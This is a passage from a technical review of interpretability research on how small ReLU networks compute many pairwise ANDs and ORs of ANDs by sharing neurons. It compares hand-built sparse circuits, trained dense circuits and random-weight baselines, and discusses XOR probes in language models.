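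The calculation also partly explains the skew in p. In a comment under the post, Newgas writes that a p other than 0.5 seems to be an advantage for an unknown reason. If neurons behave as described, the average squared error at s = 3 is lowest at about p = 0.64 and about 19% higher at p = 0.5. The predicted optimum is therefore above 0.5, as observed, but below the observed value of 0.75, where the error is about 12% higher than at the optimum.

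### Comparison with the sparse construction

In both circuits, each neuron gives each input one of two weights at random, and the readout averages over many neurons. The smaller weight is 0 in the construction of Hänni and colleagues but negative in the trained circuit, so every input affects every neuron in the trained circuit. The table compares the two circuits for m = 100, d = 1,000 and s = 3, with a density of 0.1 for the sparse construction.

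| | Sparse construction | Dense two-valued circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into one neuron | About 10 equal to 1, the rest 0 | About 75 equal to 0.1, about 25 equal to −0.25 |
| Bias divided by the upper weight | −1 | About 0.5 in the illustration |
| Neurons that contribute to one AND | About 10 | All 1,000 |
| ANDs that use one neuron | About 50 | All 4,950 |
| Neurons that fire on one input | About 28 | About 420 |

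In the plots, neither of the two clusters of weights lies near zero. One would if training had found the sparse construction, so the weights alone show that training found the other circuit.

The number of neurons that two inputs share is uninformative here because it is always 1,000. The effect of switching off a single neuron would also be hard to detect, because it would lower the readout of a true pair by at most about 0.0025, compared with 0.1 in the sparse construction. Newgas didn't run such a test, and reports the loss and the weights but not the errors for each pair. There is good evidence that the neurons are shared, but it comes from examining the weights, not from interventions.

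Class C is a more distinctive sign. These neurons have negative weights on both inputs in the pair but a positive readout weight for the AND of those inputs, which lets them cancel B1 and B2 when neither input is true. The sparse construction has no equivalent neurons, and they were also missing from a network that Newgas trained with 100 neurons and 50 true inputs, where the circuit had already broken down.

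### Does lower noise explain the dense circuit?

Newgas compares the variance of the readouts and argues that the dense circuit wins because it averages over more neurons.

The true inputs outside the pair also contribute to a neuron's total. If their weights are modelled as s independent draws, each equal to the upper weight u with probability p and the lower weight l otherwise, this contribution has variance (u − l)²sp(1 − p). The ReLU changes the variance by a factor β, which Newgas assumes is the same constant for both circuits.

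In the sparse construction, u − l = 1 and the readout averages about dp² neurons. The variance of the readout is therefore

βsp(1 − p)/(dp²) = βs(1 − p)/(dp).

In the dense circuit the readout uses all four classes. Newgas puts the total weight on each class at about 4√s and not 4, because more true inputs spread the neurons' totals over a wider range, while the classes still differ only by fixed shifts. The classes then respond more alike, and the readout needs larger weights to exploit the remaining differences. Newgas reports checking this growth empirically. Adding up the four classes and simplifying gives

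0.35² × 4² × βs²/(p(1 − p)d) = 1.96βs²/(p(1 − p)d).

So the dense circuit's variance has an extra factor of s, but its density p stays at about 0.75 as the layer grows, while the sparse construction's recommended density, log²m/√d, shrinks. Ignoring constants, the variance is s/(√d·log²m) for the sparse construction and s²/d for the dense circuit. The dense circuit's variance is smaller when s grows more slowly than √d/log²m.

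That is a statement about large networks, and the obvious check is to insert the values from the experiment. With natural logarithms, √d/log²m is 31.6/21.2, so the condition says that s should be below about 1.5, but s was 3. At the recommended density, which is 0.67 for a network of this size, the formulas give variances of

- 3 × 0.33/(1,000 × 0.67) × β, or about 0.0015β, for the sparse construction, and
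- 1.96 × 9/(0.1875 × 1,000) × β, or about 0.094β, for the dense circuit.

By this measure the sparse construction is better by a factor of more than 60, so training produced the worse circuit. The sparse construction is still better at a density of 0.1, where its variance is 0.027β. With the constants kept in, the dense circuit has the lower variance only if the density is below about 0.03. For m = 100 and s = 3, the recommended density falls to that level at around 470,000 neurons, almost a hundred times the number of pairs.

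The formulas cover only the random part of the error. The weights in the sparse construction are never negative, so interference always pushes its readouts up, and averaging over more neurons does not remove this upward shift. The next table includes both the random error and the shift. It gives the average readout for each kind of pair and the squared error averaged over the three kinds.

| Circuit | Both true (target 1) | One true (target 0) | Neither true (target 0) | Average squared error |
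|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse construction, density 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.34 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| Sparse construction, density 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| Best additive readout | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.056 |
| Dense two-valued circuit | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

At the recommended density, the sparse construction does worse than always outputting zero, which scores 0.33. Optimally rescaling and shifting its readouts reduces the error to about 0.05, only slightly better than summing the inputs, because the layer mostly computes sums at this density.

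The variance formula also overestimates the dense circuit's variance when s is small. At s = 3, the formula's readout weight of 4√s is 6.9, but a weight of about 4 is enough, which cuts the variance to a third. When neither member of a pair is true, the ReLU also removes more than half of each neuron's variance. Together these two effects reduce the estimate from 0.094β to 0.014, which is consistent with the standard deviation of 0.12 above.

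Newgas seems to be right that the dense circuit is more accurate at this size, but mainly because its errors cancel on average. To isolate the effect of the hidden weights, we can give the sparse weights the same four-class readout, which removes their systematic error on false pairs. Their average squared error is then about 0.011 at the best density of around 0.2. The dense circuit's error is still about half that (0.005), so the negative weights do help.

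The omission matters less in very wide layers, because the systematic error goes to zero along with the recommended density. Newgas's asymptotic comparison may well be correct there. The post acknowledges the approximations in the argument and leaves for later work the question of whether the measured loss follows the formula.

### Weight decay and the missing dedicated neurons

Accuracy can't fully explain why networks learn the dense circuit, because they also learn it when the layer is wide enough to give each pair its own neuron. Newgas trained networks with 5,000 and 10,000 neurons, plotted their weights, and found the dense two-valued circuit in both, with no sign of neurons dedicated to single outputs.

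The circuit is more accurate at these widths. By the calculation above, its average squared error is about 0.001 at 5,000 neurons, but dedicated neurons would bring the error to zero. Newgas believes weight decay accounts for the difference. The post also mentions weight decay as a possible explanation for the choice between the dense and the sparse circuit, before turning to the variance argument.

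The idea is that a penalty on squared weights is lower when many small weights replace a few large ones. Two weights of 1/2 have the same sum as one weight of 1 but half the penalty. A circuit in which every neuron contributes a little to every output spreads its weights as far as possible.

Weight decay pulls toward the dense circuit and away from dedicated neurons, whose squared weights sum to about three times as much. A dedicated neuron has two input weights of 1 and two readout weights of 1, since Newgas's readout lists each pair in both orders. The squares sum to 4, and no rescaling of the neuron lowers this. For all 4,950 pairs the total is 19,800, leaving out the biases. For the dense circuit with typical weights and the four-class readout, the smallest total is about 6,400 at any width.

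Even weak weight decay could favor the dense circuit. At 5,000 neurons, the dense circuit's RMS error is about 0.03. If weight decay acts as a simple penalty added to that error, a coefficient of about 0.000003 on the sum of squared weights is enough to give the dense circuit the lower total loss of the two. The paper doesn't state the strength that Newgas used.

The size of the hidden weights is further evidence that weight decay shapes these networks. Newgas observes that these weights are on the order of 1/√d and attributes this to weight decay, since the penalty is lowest when the hidden layer and the readout have equal sums of squares. For the typical circuit with 1,000 neurons, that balance occurs at weights of about 0.12 and −0.29, fairly close to the typical values of 0.1 and −0.25.

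At the size Newgas mostly studied, the dense circuit's lower error explains much better than weight decay why training didn't find the sparse construction. At 1,000 neurons and a density of 0.1, the smallest sum of squares for the sparse construction is about 6,300, practically the same as for the dense circuit. That minimum rises as the density falls, so weight decay does disfavor very sparse codes.

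A third possibility is that dedicated neurons are hard to reach by gradient descent. Training starts from random weights on all inputs, and Newgas found that such weights, left frozen, give a loss only a constant factor worse than trained weights do. Gradient descent can reach the dense circuit by adjusting these already useful weights. To produce dedicated neurons, it would have to shrink 98 of each neuron's 100 input weights to near zero and leave different neurons with different pairs. It might not reach that solution even if the loss there were lower.

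Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to train a network with 5,000 neurons and no weight decay. The other is to start a network of the same size from the dedicated solution, with weight decay on, and see whether it stays there. Newgas reports neither. Weight decay seems likely to be enough to explain the absence of dedicated neurons, but it has not been shown to be necessary.

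All these results come from one author and one task. Newgas says the runs don't amount to a full sweep over sparsity and the other parameters, and doubts that such clean two-valued weights would appear outside toy models. The inputs were never in superposition or noisy, and the loss always covered every pair. A network that has to compute only some of the ANDs benefits less from spreading each neuron over all of them.

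Gradient descent can find sparse codes on at least one other task. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that networks trained to compute many separate ReLUs under a fourth-power loss learn codes much like the hand-built ones.

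## How much untrained random weights already provide

A fitted readout can approximately recover every pairwise AND from an untrained layer of neurons with random weights. Only part of a trained network's accuracy on the all-pairs task therefore comes from training the hidden layer.

### Why a random layer contains the ANDs

Suppose each neuron has no bias and gives every input a random weight of +1 or −1. For inputs 7 and 23, some neurons have weights with the same sign, and the others have weights with opposite signs.

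If inputs 7, 23 and 61 are true, a same-sign neuron has a total of 3, 1, −1 or −3, and its output after the ReLU averages 1. An opposite-sign neuron has a total of 1 or −1, and its output averages 0.5. Twice the difference between these averages is 1, the correct answer. The totals average 0 in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the ReLU. Same-sign neurons have more widely spread totals, so their average rises more when the ReLU replaces negative totals with 0.

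If input 23 is false, the two groups have the same average, so they cancel apart from random variation, as the four neuron classes do in the dense two-valued circuit.

Hänni and colleagues prove a version of this for weights drawn from a normal distribution, a common way to initialize networks, with all biases at zero. Their readout gives a neuron the weight η if its weights on the two inputs have the same sign and −η if they don't. η is of order √s/d, chosen so that the readout averages 1 when both inputs are true. The product of the two weights would also work, because the argument relies only on the readout weight changing sign whenever either input weight does. The error is Õ(1/√d), so reading every AND to within ε takes Õ(1/ε²) neurons, the same form as for the sparse construction.

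Constant factors matter at the network sizes people train. With s = 3, the standard deviation of this readout is about 7.3/√d, or 0.23 for 1,000 neurons. Its average squared error is about 0.053, only slightly below the 0.056 of the best additive readout. For m = 100, getting every readout within 1/4 of the correct value on every input would take roughly 36,000 neurons, more than seven times the number of pairs. The error grows roughly in proportion to s. With ten true inputs and 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation is about 0.85, which makes the readout useless.

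The right value of η also depends on how many inputs are true. If η is set for three true inputs, the readout for a true pair is about 1.4 when only two are true. The theorem in the main text covers all input vectors with at most s true values, but the proof in the appendix assumes that these vectors all have about the same length. Hänni and colleagues remove that assumption by adding two layers that equalize the lengths. The problem doesn't arise in Newgas's main experiments, where exactly three inputs are always true.

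Hänni and colleagues offer the theorem as evidence that networks could learn to represent many ANDs from an ordinary initialization. But the theorem also means that finding readable ANDs in a trained network is weak evidence about what training did.

### Freezing the first layer

Newgas ran the frozen-layer control, which trains only the readout. In a network with 10,000 neurons and uniformly distributed weights, the readout weights followed a pattern similar to that in the fully trained networks. Newgas found that the learned two-valued weights lowered the loss, but only by a constant factor.

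One would expect training to improve on random weights by a constant factor, because Newgas estimates the variance of the trained circuit's readout at order s²/d, the same order as the random layer's. Training lowers the error at a given width without changing how fast the error falls as the layer grows.

The paper's text doesn't quantify the factor, but we can estimate it by giving several hidden layers the same simple readout, with one weight per neuron class. The table assumes d = 1,000 and s = 3, with each readout scaled so that true pairs average 1. The untrained layers have no bias.

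| Weights into each neuron | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Untrained, normally distributed | 0.030 |
| Untrained, uniformly distributed | 0.020 |
| Untrained, +1 or −1 at random | 0.011 |
| Typical trained values, 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.005 |

On this estimate, training reduces the squared error to about a quarter of what uniform random weights give, which halves the RMS error. Randomly drawing weights of +1 and −1 would give about half of that reduction in RMS error without training. A weight near zero makes a neuron almost insensitive to that input, so the neuron adds noise to the readout of a pair but little signal. Weights of +1 and −1 avoid this. The remaining gain comes from the trained circuit's unequal weights and its bias. A trained readout isn't limited to one weight per class, so the real factor could be somewhat different.

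Newgas found that with ten or more true inputs, even full training sometimes left the hidden weights at their random initial values and relied entirely on the readout. This happened particularly when there were no more neurons than inputs.

In light of this control, Newgas reinterprets the whole paper as showing that if sparse true/false features are stored in sufficiently random directions, a linear readout can recover any boolean circuit on them, with some error. This is mostly right, but storage alone isn't enough, because a linear readout can recover the ANDs only after the random sums pass through the ReLUs.

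### The puzzle of XOR directions

Random or shared neurons may also help explain the odd finding that linear readouts can find the XOR of two properties in language models. XOR is true when exactly one of the properties is present. No weighted sum of the two properties separates the true cases from the false ones, so a network has to compute something nonlinear before a linear readout can find XOR.

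In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Marks tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023. Each input was a statement about a city's location, sometimes negated, that started with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. A probe could classify almost perfectly whether an input either started with "Alice" or contained the word "not", but not both, although this property had no obvious use for the model.

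The finding didn't hold equally well in every test. One commenter, using a different model and dataset, got over 90% accuracy on each property but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe for "at least one is true" matches XOR in three of the four cases, so 75% is no evidence of XOR. Another commenter reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

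Marks was puzzled that XORs are readable, because this should make probes transfer poorly to new data, yet in practice they often transfer reasonably well. Suppose someone trains a probe for v₁ only on examples where v₂ is false. On those examples, v₁ and v₁ XOR v₂ are identical. If both are equally prominent in the activity, the probe learns an equal mixture of the two, and its accuracy drops to 50% when v₂ is true.

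Newgas's explanation is that XOR can be read from the same hidden layer as AND, but needs larger readout weights than v₁ does. The next table gives the total readout weight on each neuron class of the dense two-valued circuit. As before, class A has the upper weight on both inputs, B1 only on v₁, B2 only on v₂, and C on neither.

| Target | A | B1 | B2 | C | Sum of squared readout weights, d = 1,000 |
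|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 0.27 |
| v₁ AND v₂ | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 0.46 |
| v₁ XOR v₂ | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 3.3 |

(The paper has B1 and B2 the other way round in the first row, which under its own definition of the classes gives v₂.)

For example, when only v₁ is true, class B1 outputs 0.15 and classes B2 and C output 0, so the XOR readout is 20/3 × 0.15 = 1. When both inputs are true, all three classes output 0, so the readout is 0.

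The sum of squared weights is about twelve times as large for the XOR readout as for the v₁ readout, so its norm is about 3.5 times as large. Much of that sum comes from class C, where a large total weight is spread over only about 62 neurons. A penalty on squared weights therefore pushes a probe toward v₁. It does the same in an untrained layer with normally distributed weights, where the XOR readout is about five times as large as the v₁ readout. Newgas notes that a penalty on the absolute values of the weights can reverse the preference for some settings.

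Suppose we ignore all inputs except v₁ and v₂, and choose the probe with the smallest sum of squared weights that outputs 0 when neither is true and 1 when only v₁ is true. This probe outputs 0.48 when only v₂ is true and 1.35 when both are true. A cut-off of 0.5 still classifies v₁ correctly in all four cases, but only narrowly when v₂ alone is true. The account therefore explains why probes can transfer and why they might do so imperfectly.

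It is less clear whether the theorem about random weights explains the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B. Hänni and colleagues suggest that it could, but Marks had already run a control that shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. A probe could still read the two basic properties, but its accuracy on their XOR didn't exceed 75%, so random weights of that kind were evidently not enough.

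This doesn't contradict the theorem. A language model's activity reflects many properties at once, and the random layer's error grows with the number of active inputs. In a small test with random networks, described in the comments on the same post, XOR became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. Copies should help because they increase a feature's share of each neuron's total.

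The control is also compatible with Newgas's account, in which XOR is a by-product of other boolean functions the model has learned to compute, because shuffling would destroy those functions too. But the evidence for that account comes from a toy network, and Newgas doesn't identify a circuit that does this in a language model.

### Readable is not the same as used

Because ANDs can also be read out of random layers, a successful readout doesn't establish that training arranged the hidden layer to compute them, or that the rest of the network uses them. Shi and colleagues call the second problem a gap between existence and use, and point out that a successful AND probe may be detecting functions available in random activity. Hänni and colleagues draw the same lesson for sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into a long list of candidate features. Some of those features may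 play no part in what the network does next.

A readout that beats every additive one still shows that the neurons computed something nonlinear, though perhaps without any training. The readout can't achieve this by memorizing, because with m = 100 and d = 1,000, each output has only 1,001 adjustable readout parameters and has to be right on 161,700 inputs.

To show that training contributed, a trained layer has to be compared with a frozen random layer of the same width, with a readout trained equally long on the same loss. On the related task of computing many separate ReLUs, Shi and colleagues cite a random-network baseline with 56 times the trained network's loss. Because that loss is the fourth power of the error, the baseline's errors are only about 2.7 times as large, and the factor of 56 is not directly comparable to the much smaller factor on the all-pairs task.

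Restricting the readout makes the comparison sharper, either by requiring all pairs to use the same four class weights, as in the first table above, or by capping the sum of squared readout weights. A cap is fair only if the hidden layers have outputs of similar size, because doubling a network's hidden activity allows its readout weights to be halved without changing its output.

Switching off one neuron in the frozen network would make the outputs for many ANDs slightly less accurate, just as in the trained network. That would show that the outputs depend on shared neurons, but not that training set up the sharing. Testing whether a network uses an AND requires changing the hidden activity so that the readout of that AND changes but the readouts of the inputs don't, then checking whether later computation changes accordingly. On the separate-ReLU task, moving one feature's activity onto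 another feature's neurons did change the output as predicted. The all-pairs networks can't be used to find out which readable ANDs a larger network would use, because they have no computation after the readout and are trained to output every AND.

Compared with the random baseline, training contributes less to the all-pairs results than the low loss suggests. Thousands of ANDs can already be read from shared neurons in a frozen random layer, and training doesn't make the error fall faster with width. Training does make the readouts more accurate by moving the hidden weights from a continuous spread to two values per neuron. The frozen layer lacks this two-value structure, so gradient descent must have produced it.

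## Networks trained to output an OR of ANDs

In the all-pairs task, every AND has its own output, so the readout can combine the neurons differently for each one. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) trains networks on a variant with a single output, which should be true if at least one AND on a fixed list is true. The training data contains example inputs and their correct outputs, but not the list. The output doesn't have to indicate which AND was true, so the network could succeed without distinguishing the ANDs. An OR of ANDs is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and it is read-once if each input appears in it only once.

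An additive readout with a cut-off can compute a single AND, but not an OR of two ANDs. Suppose the two ANDs are "3 and 11" and "9 and 13". An additive readout's values for the inputs {3, 11} and {9, 13} have the same sum as its values for {3, 9} and {11, 13}. The first two values would have to be above the cut-off and the last two below it, which is impossible if the sums are equal. A network that gets every input right must therefore have computed something nonlinear, even if its output is judged only by which side of the cut-off it falls on.

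Unlike the all-pairs task, this task requires the network to learn which inputs are paired. There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 inputs into pairs, and the single output has only one weight per neuron, so most of the information about the pairing has to be in the hidden weights.

### Eight pairs and sixteen neurons

The main example has m = 16 inputs, numbered 0 to 15 and randomly divided into eight pairs, and d = 16 hidden neurons with biases. The network computes a weighted sum of the neurons' values, with no constant added, and a sigmoid function turns this sum into an output between 0 and 1. Outputs above 0.5, which come from sums above 0, count as true. Adler and colleagues used 30,000 random training examples, each with between two and six true inputs. About half of the examples made the formula true. They trained the network for 2,000 passes over these examples with a cross-entropy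 loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers heavily.

The trained weights look patternless at first. Adler and colleagues made the pattern visible by placing the two members of each pair side by side and separating the neurons by the sign of their output weight. Neurons with a positive output weight, here called supporting neurons, push the answer toward true, and those with a negative output weight, here called opposing neurons, push it toward false.

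In every supporting neuron, the two inputs in each pair have nearly identical weights. With random weights, even the signs would agree only half the time. Inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs 9 and 13 both have them on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and inputs 5 and 12 on neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. These overlapping sets are the codes of the three ANDs, and neuron 6 belongs to all three.

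This closely resembles the circuit with one code per AND that Adler and Shavit had built by hand. But the trained network's weights vary in size, and inputs outside a neuron's codes often have negative weights where the hand-built circuit has zeros.

Every supporting neuron also has a clearly negative bias, as expected if it computes ANDs. Adler and colleagues compared these networks with ones trained to output a plain OR of all 16 inputs, which needs no threshold. Over ten training runs of each kind, the supporting neurons had an average bias of −0.61 for the OR of ANDs and 0.008 for the plain OR. In the plain OR networks, every supporting neuron's bias was within about 0.03 of zero. The size of a bias is hard to interpret without the size of the weights, but the difference between the two tasks is informative.

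### One true input and one false one

The formula is true when only inputs 3 and 11 are true, but false when only inputs 3 and 4 are true, because input 4's partner is input 0. The codes of inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4.

The table shows both cases with simplified weights. Every input weight is 1 or −1, and supporting neurons have a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1. Neuron 3, an opposing neuron, has no bias and an output weight of −2. Its input weights have the same signs as in the trained network, positive for inputs 3 and 4 and negative for input 11.

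| | Inputs 3 and 11 true | Inputs 3 and 4 true |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting neurons that fire | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 0, 4 |
| Their contribution | 6 | 2 |
| Output of neuron 3 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 1) = 2 |
| Its contribution | 0 | −4 |
| Sum | 6 | −2 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Neuron 4 has positive weights for four different pairs and responds in much the same way to any two of those eight inputs, so its activation alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The network's output depends on how many supporting neurons fire together and on the opposing neuron.

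Other false inputs are easier to mistake for true ones. In the three codes above, inputs 3 and 5 share three neurons (6, 10 and 15) although they aren't a pair, while inputs 9 and 13 are a pair and share only four. The counts of supporting neurons differ by only one, so the network has to rely on the exact sizes of the weights or on its opposing neurons to distinguish the two cases.

### What the opposing neurons add

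Opposing neurons tend to have weights of opposite sign on the two members of a pair. These weights roughly cancel when both members are true, but the neuron may fire when only one is. Adler and colleagues describe this as essentially an XOR.

For each pair of inputs, v₁ AND v₂ equals (v₁ + v₂ − (v₁ XOR v₂))/2. Summing over all pairs shows that the number of complete pairs is half the difference between the number of true inputs and the number of true inputs whose partner is false. A network can therefore detect complete pairs by adding up the inputs and subtracting the unmatched ones.

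A single opposing neuron is a poor measure of how many true inputs are unmatched, because some of those inputs have negative weights and can bring its output to 0. Several neurons with different signs measure this better. If each pair gets the weights 1 and −1 in random order and the neuron has no bias, its output averages 0 with no unmatched true inputs, 0.5 with one or two, 0.75 with three or four, and 0.94 with five or six. This separates true instances from false ones clearly when only two inputs are true. With six true inputs the separation is much weaker, because a true instance can contain four unmatched inputs (0.75) and a false one contains six (0.94), so the supporting neurons matter more.

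For any pair, the B1 and B2 neurons of the dense two-valued circuit oppose the AND in a similar way. But the same neuron can support another AND, because each AND has its own readout weights. In a network with one output, a neuron either supports all the ANDs or opposes them all.

Some opposing neurons were unavoidable in the 16-neuron network. Its output has no constant, so the sum can fall below 0 only if a neuron with a negative output weight fires. The missing constant can't be the whole explanation, because Adler and colleagues also trained networks with an output constant, on ANDs of four inputs, and about half the neurons were still opposing.

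The proportion of opposing neurons depends on the training examples. When 90% of the examples were true instances, very few neurons ended up opposing. As a partial explanation, Adler and colleagues note that a true example never lowers an output weight and a false example never raises one.

Supporting and opposing neurons swap roles when the formula is an AND of ORs, such as "(3 or 11) and (9 or 12)" and so on for eight pairs. Most neurons were opposing, although Adler and colleagues had expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs. The two variables in a pair had negative weights to the same neurons, usually with a positive bias. A neuron of the form ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂) fires only when both inputs are false, and one such pair is enough to make the whole formula false. The network had therefore learned an OR of ANDs again, but one that is true when the formula is false.

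### Recovering the list of ANDs from the weights

Adler and colleagues could reconstruct the hidden formula from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight, then predicted each input's partner by finding the other input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own across the neurons. Taking absolute values lets both kinds of neuron contribute, since partners have similar weights in supporting neurons and roughly opposite weights in opposing neurons.

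They tested the method on formulas and hidden layers of several sizes, with different amounts of training data and ten random formulas for each combination. It almost always recovered the entire formula once there was about as much training data as the network needed to get a low error on new inputs. The pairs therefore became visible in the weights at about the point where the network had learned the formula and not just its training examples.

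The result is good evidence that training encoded the pairing in the hidden weights. It is little help in determining whether neurons are shared, because a network with one dedicated neuron per AND would pass the same test. In that network, both members of a pair would have their one large weight on the same neuron. The evidence for sharing comes from the overlapping codes.

The codes can also be present without being visible in the hidden weights. In another experiment, a fixed matrix mixed the inputs before they reached the hidden layer. The hidden weights then looked random, and a neuron's largest weights didn't indicate which inputs it served. Multiplying the hidden weights by the mixing matrix revealed the codes.

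### How the codes form during training

Adler and colleagues tracked the codes through training in networks with 32 inputs, 32 neurons and four ANDs of four inputs each. In a supporting neuron that belongs to an AND's code, all four of that AND's inputs have positive weights. If the signs were random, this would happen in one case in 16, and the most common pattern would be two positive and two negative weights, in six cases out of 16.

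The all-positive pattern became much more common in supporting neurons during the first pass over the data and stopped increasing after the second. Gradient descent evidently finds the codes easily, since two passes are about 600 weight updates, going by the 20,000 examples and batches of 64 that Adler and colleagues report for these experiments.

Performance was still poor at that point. The paper reports an error of around 55%, which is presumably a cross-entropy loss of 0.55, since being wrong 55% of the time would be worse than guessing. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

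The remaining improvement came with a slower change in the opposing neurons, which moved from two positive and two negative weights per AND toward one positive and three negative. Adler and colleagues illustrate the later pattern with weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1. If all four inputs are true, the total is 0 and the neuron does not fire. If one of the inputs with weight −1 is false, the total is 1 and the neuron fires. If the input with weight 2 is false, the total is −2, so other neurons have to detect that case.

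Near misses of this kind were the hard part of the task, because every false training example contained three of the four inputs of some AND. So how much a network relies on its opposing neurons probably depends on which false examples it has to reject.

### Sharing neurons without needing to

The 16-neuron network had only eight ANDs to compute. Eight neurons could each have computed the AND of one pair without interference, and a ninth with a constant output could have pulled the sum below 0 whenever no pair was complete. Training still produced overlapping codes, so the ANDs share neurons even though the network has twice as many neurons as ANDs.

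An even clearer case has 32 inputs, 16 neurons and just two ANDs, each of which requires three inputs to be true and a fourth to be false. One AND used neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the other used 1, 2, 3 and 5. The second AND had smaller weights on the two shared neurons, so most of its signal came from neurons 2 and 5. The network worked well despite the overlap. Adler and colleagues traced two examples for the first AND, and the network output 0.9999 when the AND was satisfied and 0.0015 when it was not.

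Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds shared codes because far more sets of weights compute the formula with shared codes than with dedicated neurons. There are therefore probably more local minima with shared codes, and training is likely to settle in one of them. By a rough count, there are about 5 × 10⁸ ways to give eight ANDs a different neuron each out of 16. If each AND can instead have any five out of ten supporting neurons, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the codes. Many of those choices would work badly, but even a tiny fraction of them would outnumber the dedicated solutions.

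They believe this but didn't test it, and they say it needs more evidence or a proof. The number of solutions also doesn't determine where training ends up, since that depends on where it starts and which way the loss slopes from there.

They compare their explanation to a result from *What Causes Polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2024), which shows that neurons can by chance come to represent several features even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. An earlier report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in more detail. A small network learns to reconstruct its inputs, with a penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron. The neuron that happens to match a feature best at the start usually ends up representing it. Two features have the same best match with probability 1/d, and training can make such an overlap permanent.

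That mechanism accounts for much less sharing than the 16-neuron network shows. If each of eight ANDs were assigned one of 16 neurons at random, only 28/16 = 1.75 pairs of ANDs would overlap on average. The three codes listed earlier alone give three overlapping pairs, and each code contains at least four neurons. The reconstruction experiment also presented one feature at a time, so shared neurons rarely caused any harm. A commenter on the report predicted that the overlaps would mostly disappear if features occurred together. In Adler and colleagues' experiment, several inputs are always true together, and the sharing persists.

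Shi and colleagues conclude from the work on chance overlaps that when a neuron responds to several features, this doesn't by itself show why they are mixed. This applies to the 16-neuron network, where a shortage of neurons can't explain why features share them.

In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) trained networks on the same kind of formula and found that they converged to neurons that each match one AND, even though many other networks fit the training data perfectly. This is the strongest evidence against explaining the outcome by the number of solutions. They connect the result to gradient descent's tendency to favor solutions with small weights. They prove that, in their setting, the networks with the smallest weights that fit the data with a margin are exactly those whose neurons match the ANDs.

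Two differences in the set-up could explain why the outcomes differ. First, Bronstein and colleagues used a convex network, whose output is a convex function of its inputs. With one layer of ReLU neurons, this essentially rules out negative output weights, so opposing neurons can't cancel the interference from shared codes. Second, their inputs were uniformly distributed, so half of them were true on average. With 16 inputs, that would be eight at a time, compared with two to six in Adler and colleagues' experiment, and shared neurons would interfere much more. No experiment has separated the two differences. But the result shows that gradient descent can find dedicated neurons even when many alternative solutions exist.

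Networks can also share neurons between ANDs because training fails to find a better circuit. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained networks with eight neurons on an OR of eight four-input ANDs, with no inputs shared between ANDs. The networks had an output bias, so one neuron per AND would have computed the formula exactly, but the trained networks reached only 78.7% accuracy. Four of the ANDs had clear codes, and the weights for the other four were more diffuse.

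Kong and colleagues then split each neuron into two, gave each new neuron half of the inputs, and trained further with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept the inputs of each AND together and to 88.7% when it was random. The original network therefore had enough neurons, but gradient descent had mixed together ANDs that it could have kept separate. This fits the idea that training gets stuck in overlapping solutions. It also means that sharing neurons is sometimes worse than keeping the ANDs separate.

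### Whether the ANDs stay separate inside the network

Adler and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to output the OR also encodes which AND was true, although the task does not obviously require it. The correct output was true if a row of 128 inputs contained four consecutive true values. This is an OR of 125 ANDs, one for each starting position. The network had 128 neurons, and after 20 passes over 10,000 examples it was right on 99% of new inputs.

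The codes were again visible in the weights. For each starting position, an average of 12.8 supporting neurons had four positive weights in a row, and all of them had a negative bias. The codes of two different positions shared 2.35 neurons on average. Only 70 neurons were part of any code, so each was part of about 23 codes.

Adler and colleagues then tried to identify the matching positions from the hidden activity. They counted a position as a match when every neuron in its code reached an activity threshold calculated from the weights. The method used no opposing neurons and no trained readout. Over 50 training runs with 2,000 test inputs each, it found exactly the right set of positions for 82.6% of the inputs.

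That figure includes inputs without any match, for which the correct set is empty. About half the inputs had no match, and the method was right on 93.2% of those, so it must have been right on about 72% of the inputs that did contain a match. That is far better than chance with 125 positions to choose from. The result also partly addresses the concern that ANDs can be read from random neurons, because the codes came directly from the trained weights and not from a fitted readout.

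This comes closer to computation in superposition than the 16-neuron example, since 125 ANDs used only 70 supporting neurons. But the whole hidden layer had more neurons than ANDs. The inputs also made sharing neurons unusually easy, because all the true inputs in an example lay within eight consecutive positions. The same neuron could therefore be used for two distant positions without interference.

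Adding outputs is a more direct way to make a network represent some of the ANDs separately. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 32 neurons to compute two formulas at once, each an OR of eight four-input ANDs. Each formula used every input once. After 1,000 passes over 50,000 examples, both outputs were right on 97.30% of new examples.

The network mostly divided its neurons between the two outputs. Some supported the first output, some supported the second, and 12 opposed both. A supporting neuron had matching positive weights for the ANDs of one formula, so those ANDs shared neurons. Its weights looked random when sorted by the ANDs of the other formula, and its output weight for that formula was much smaller.

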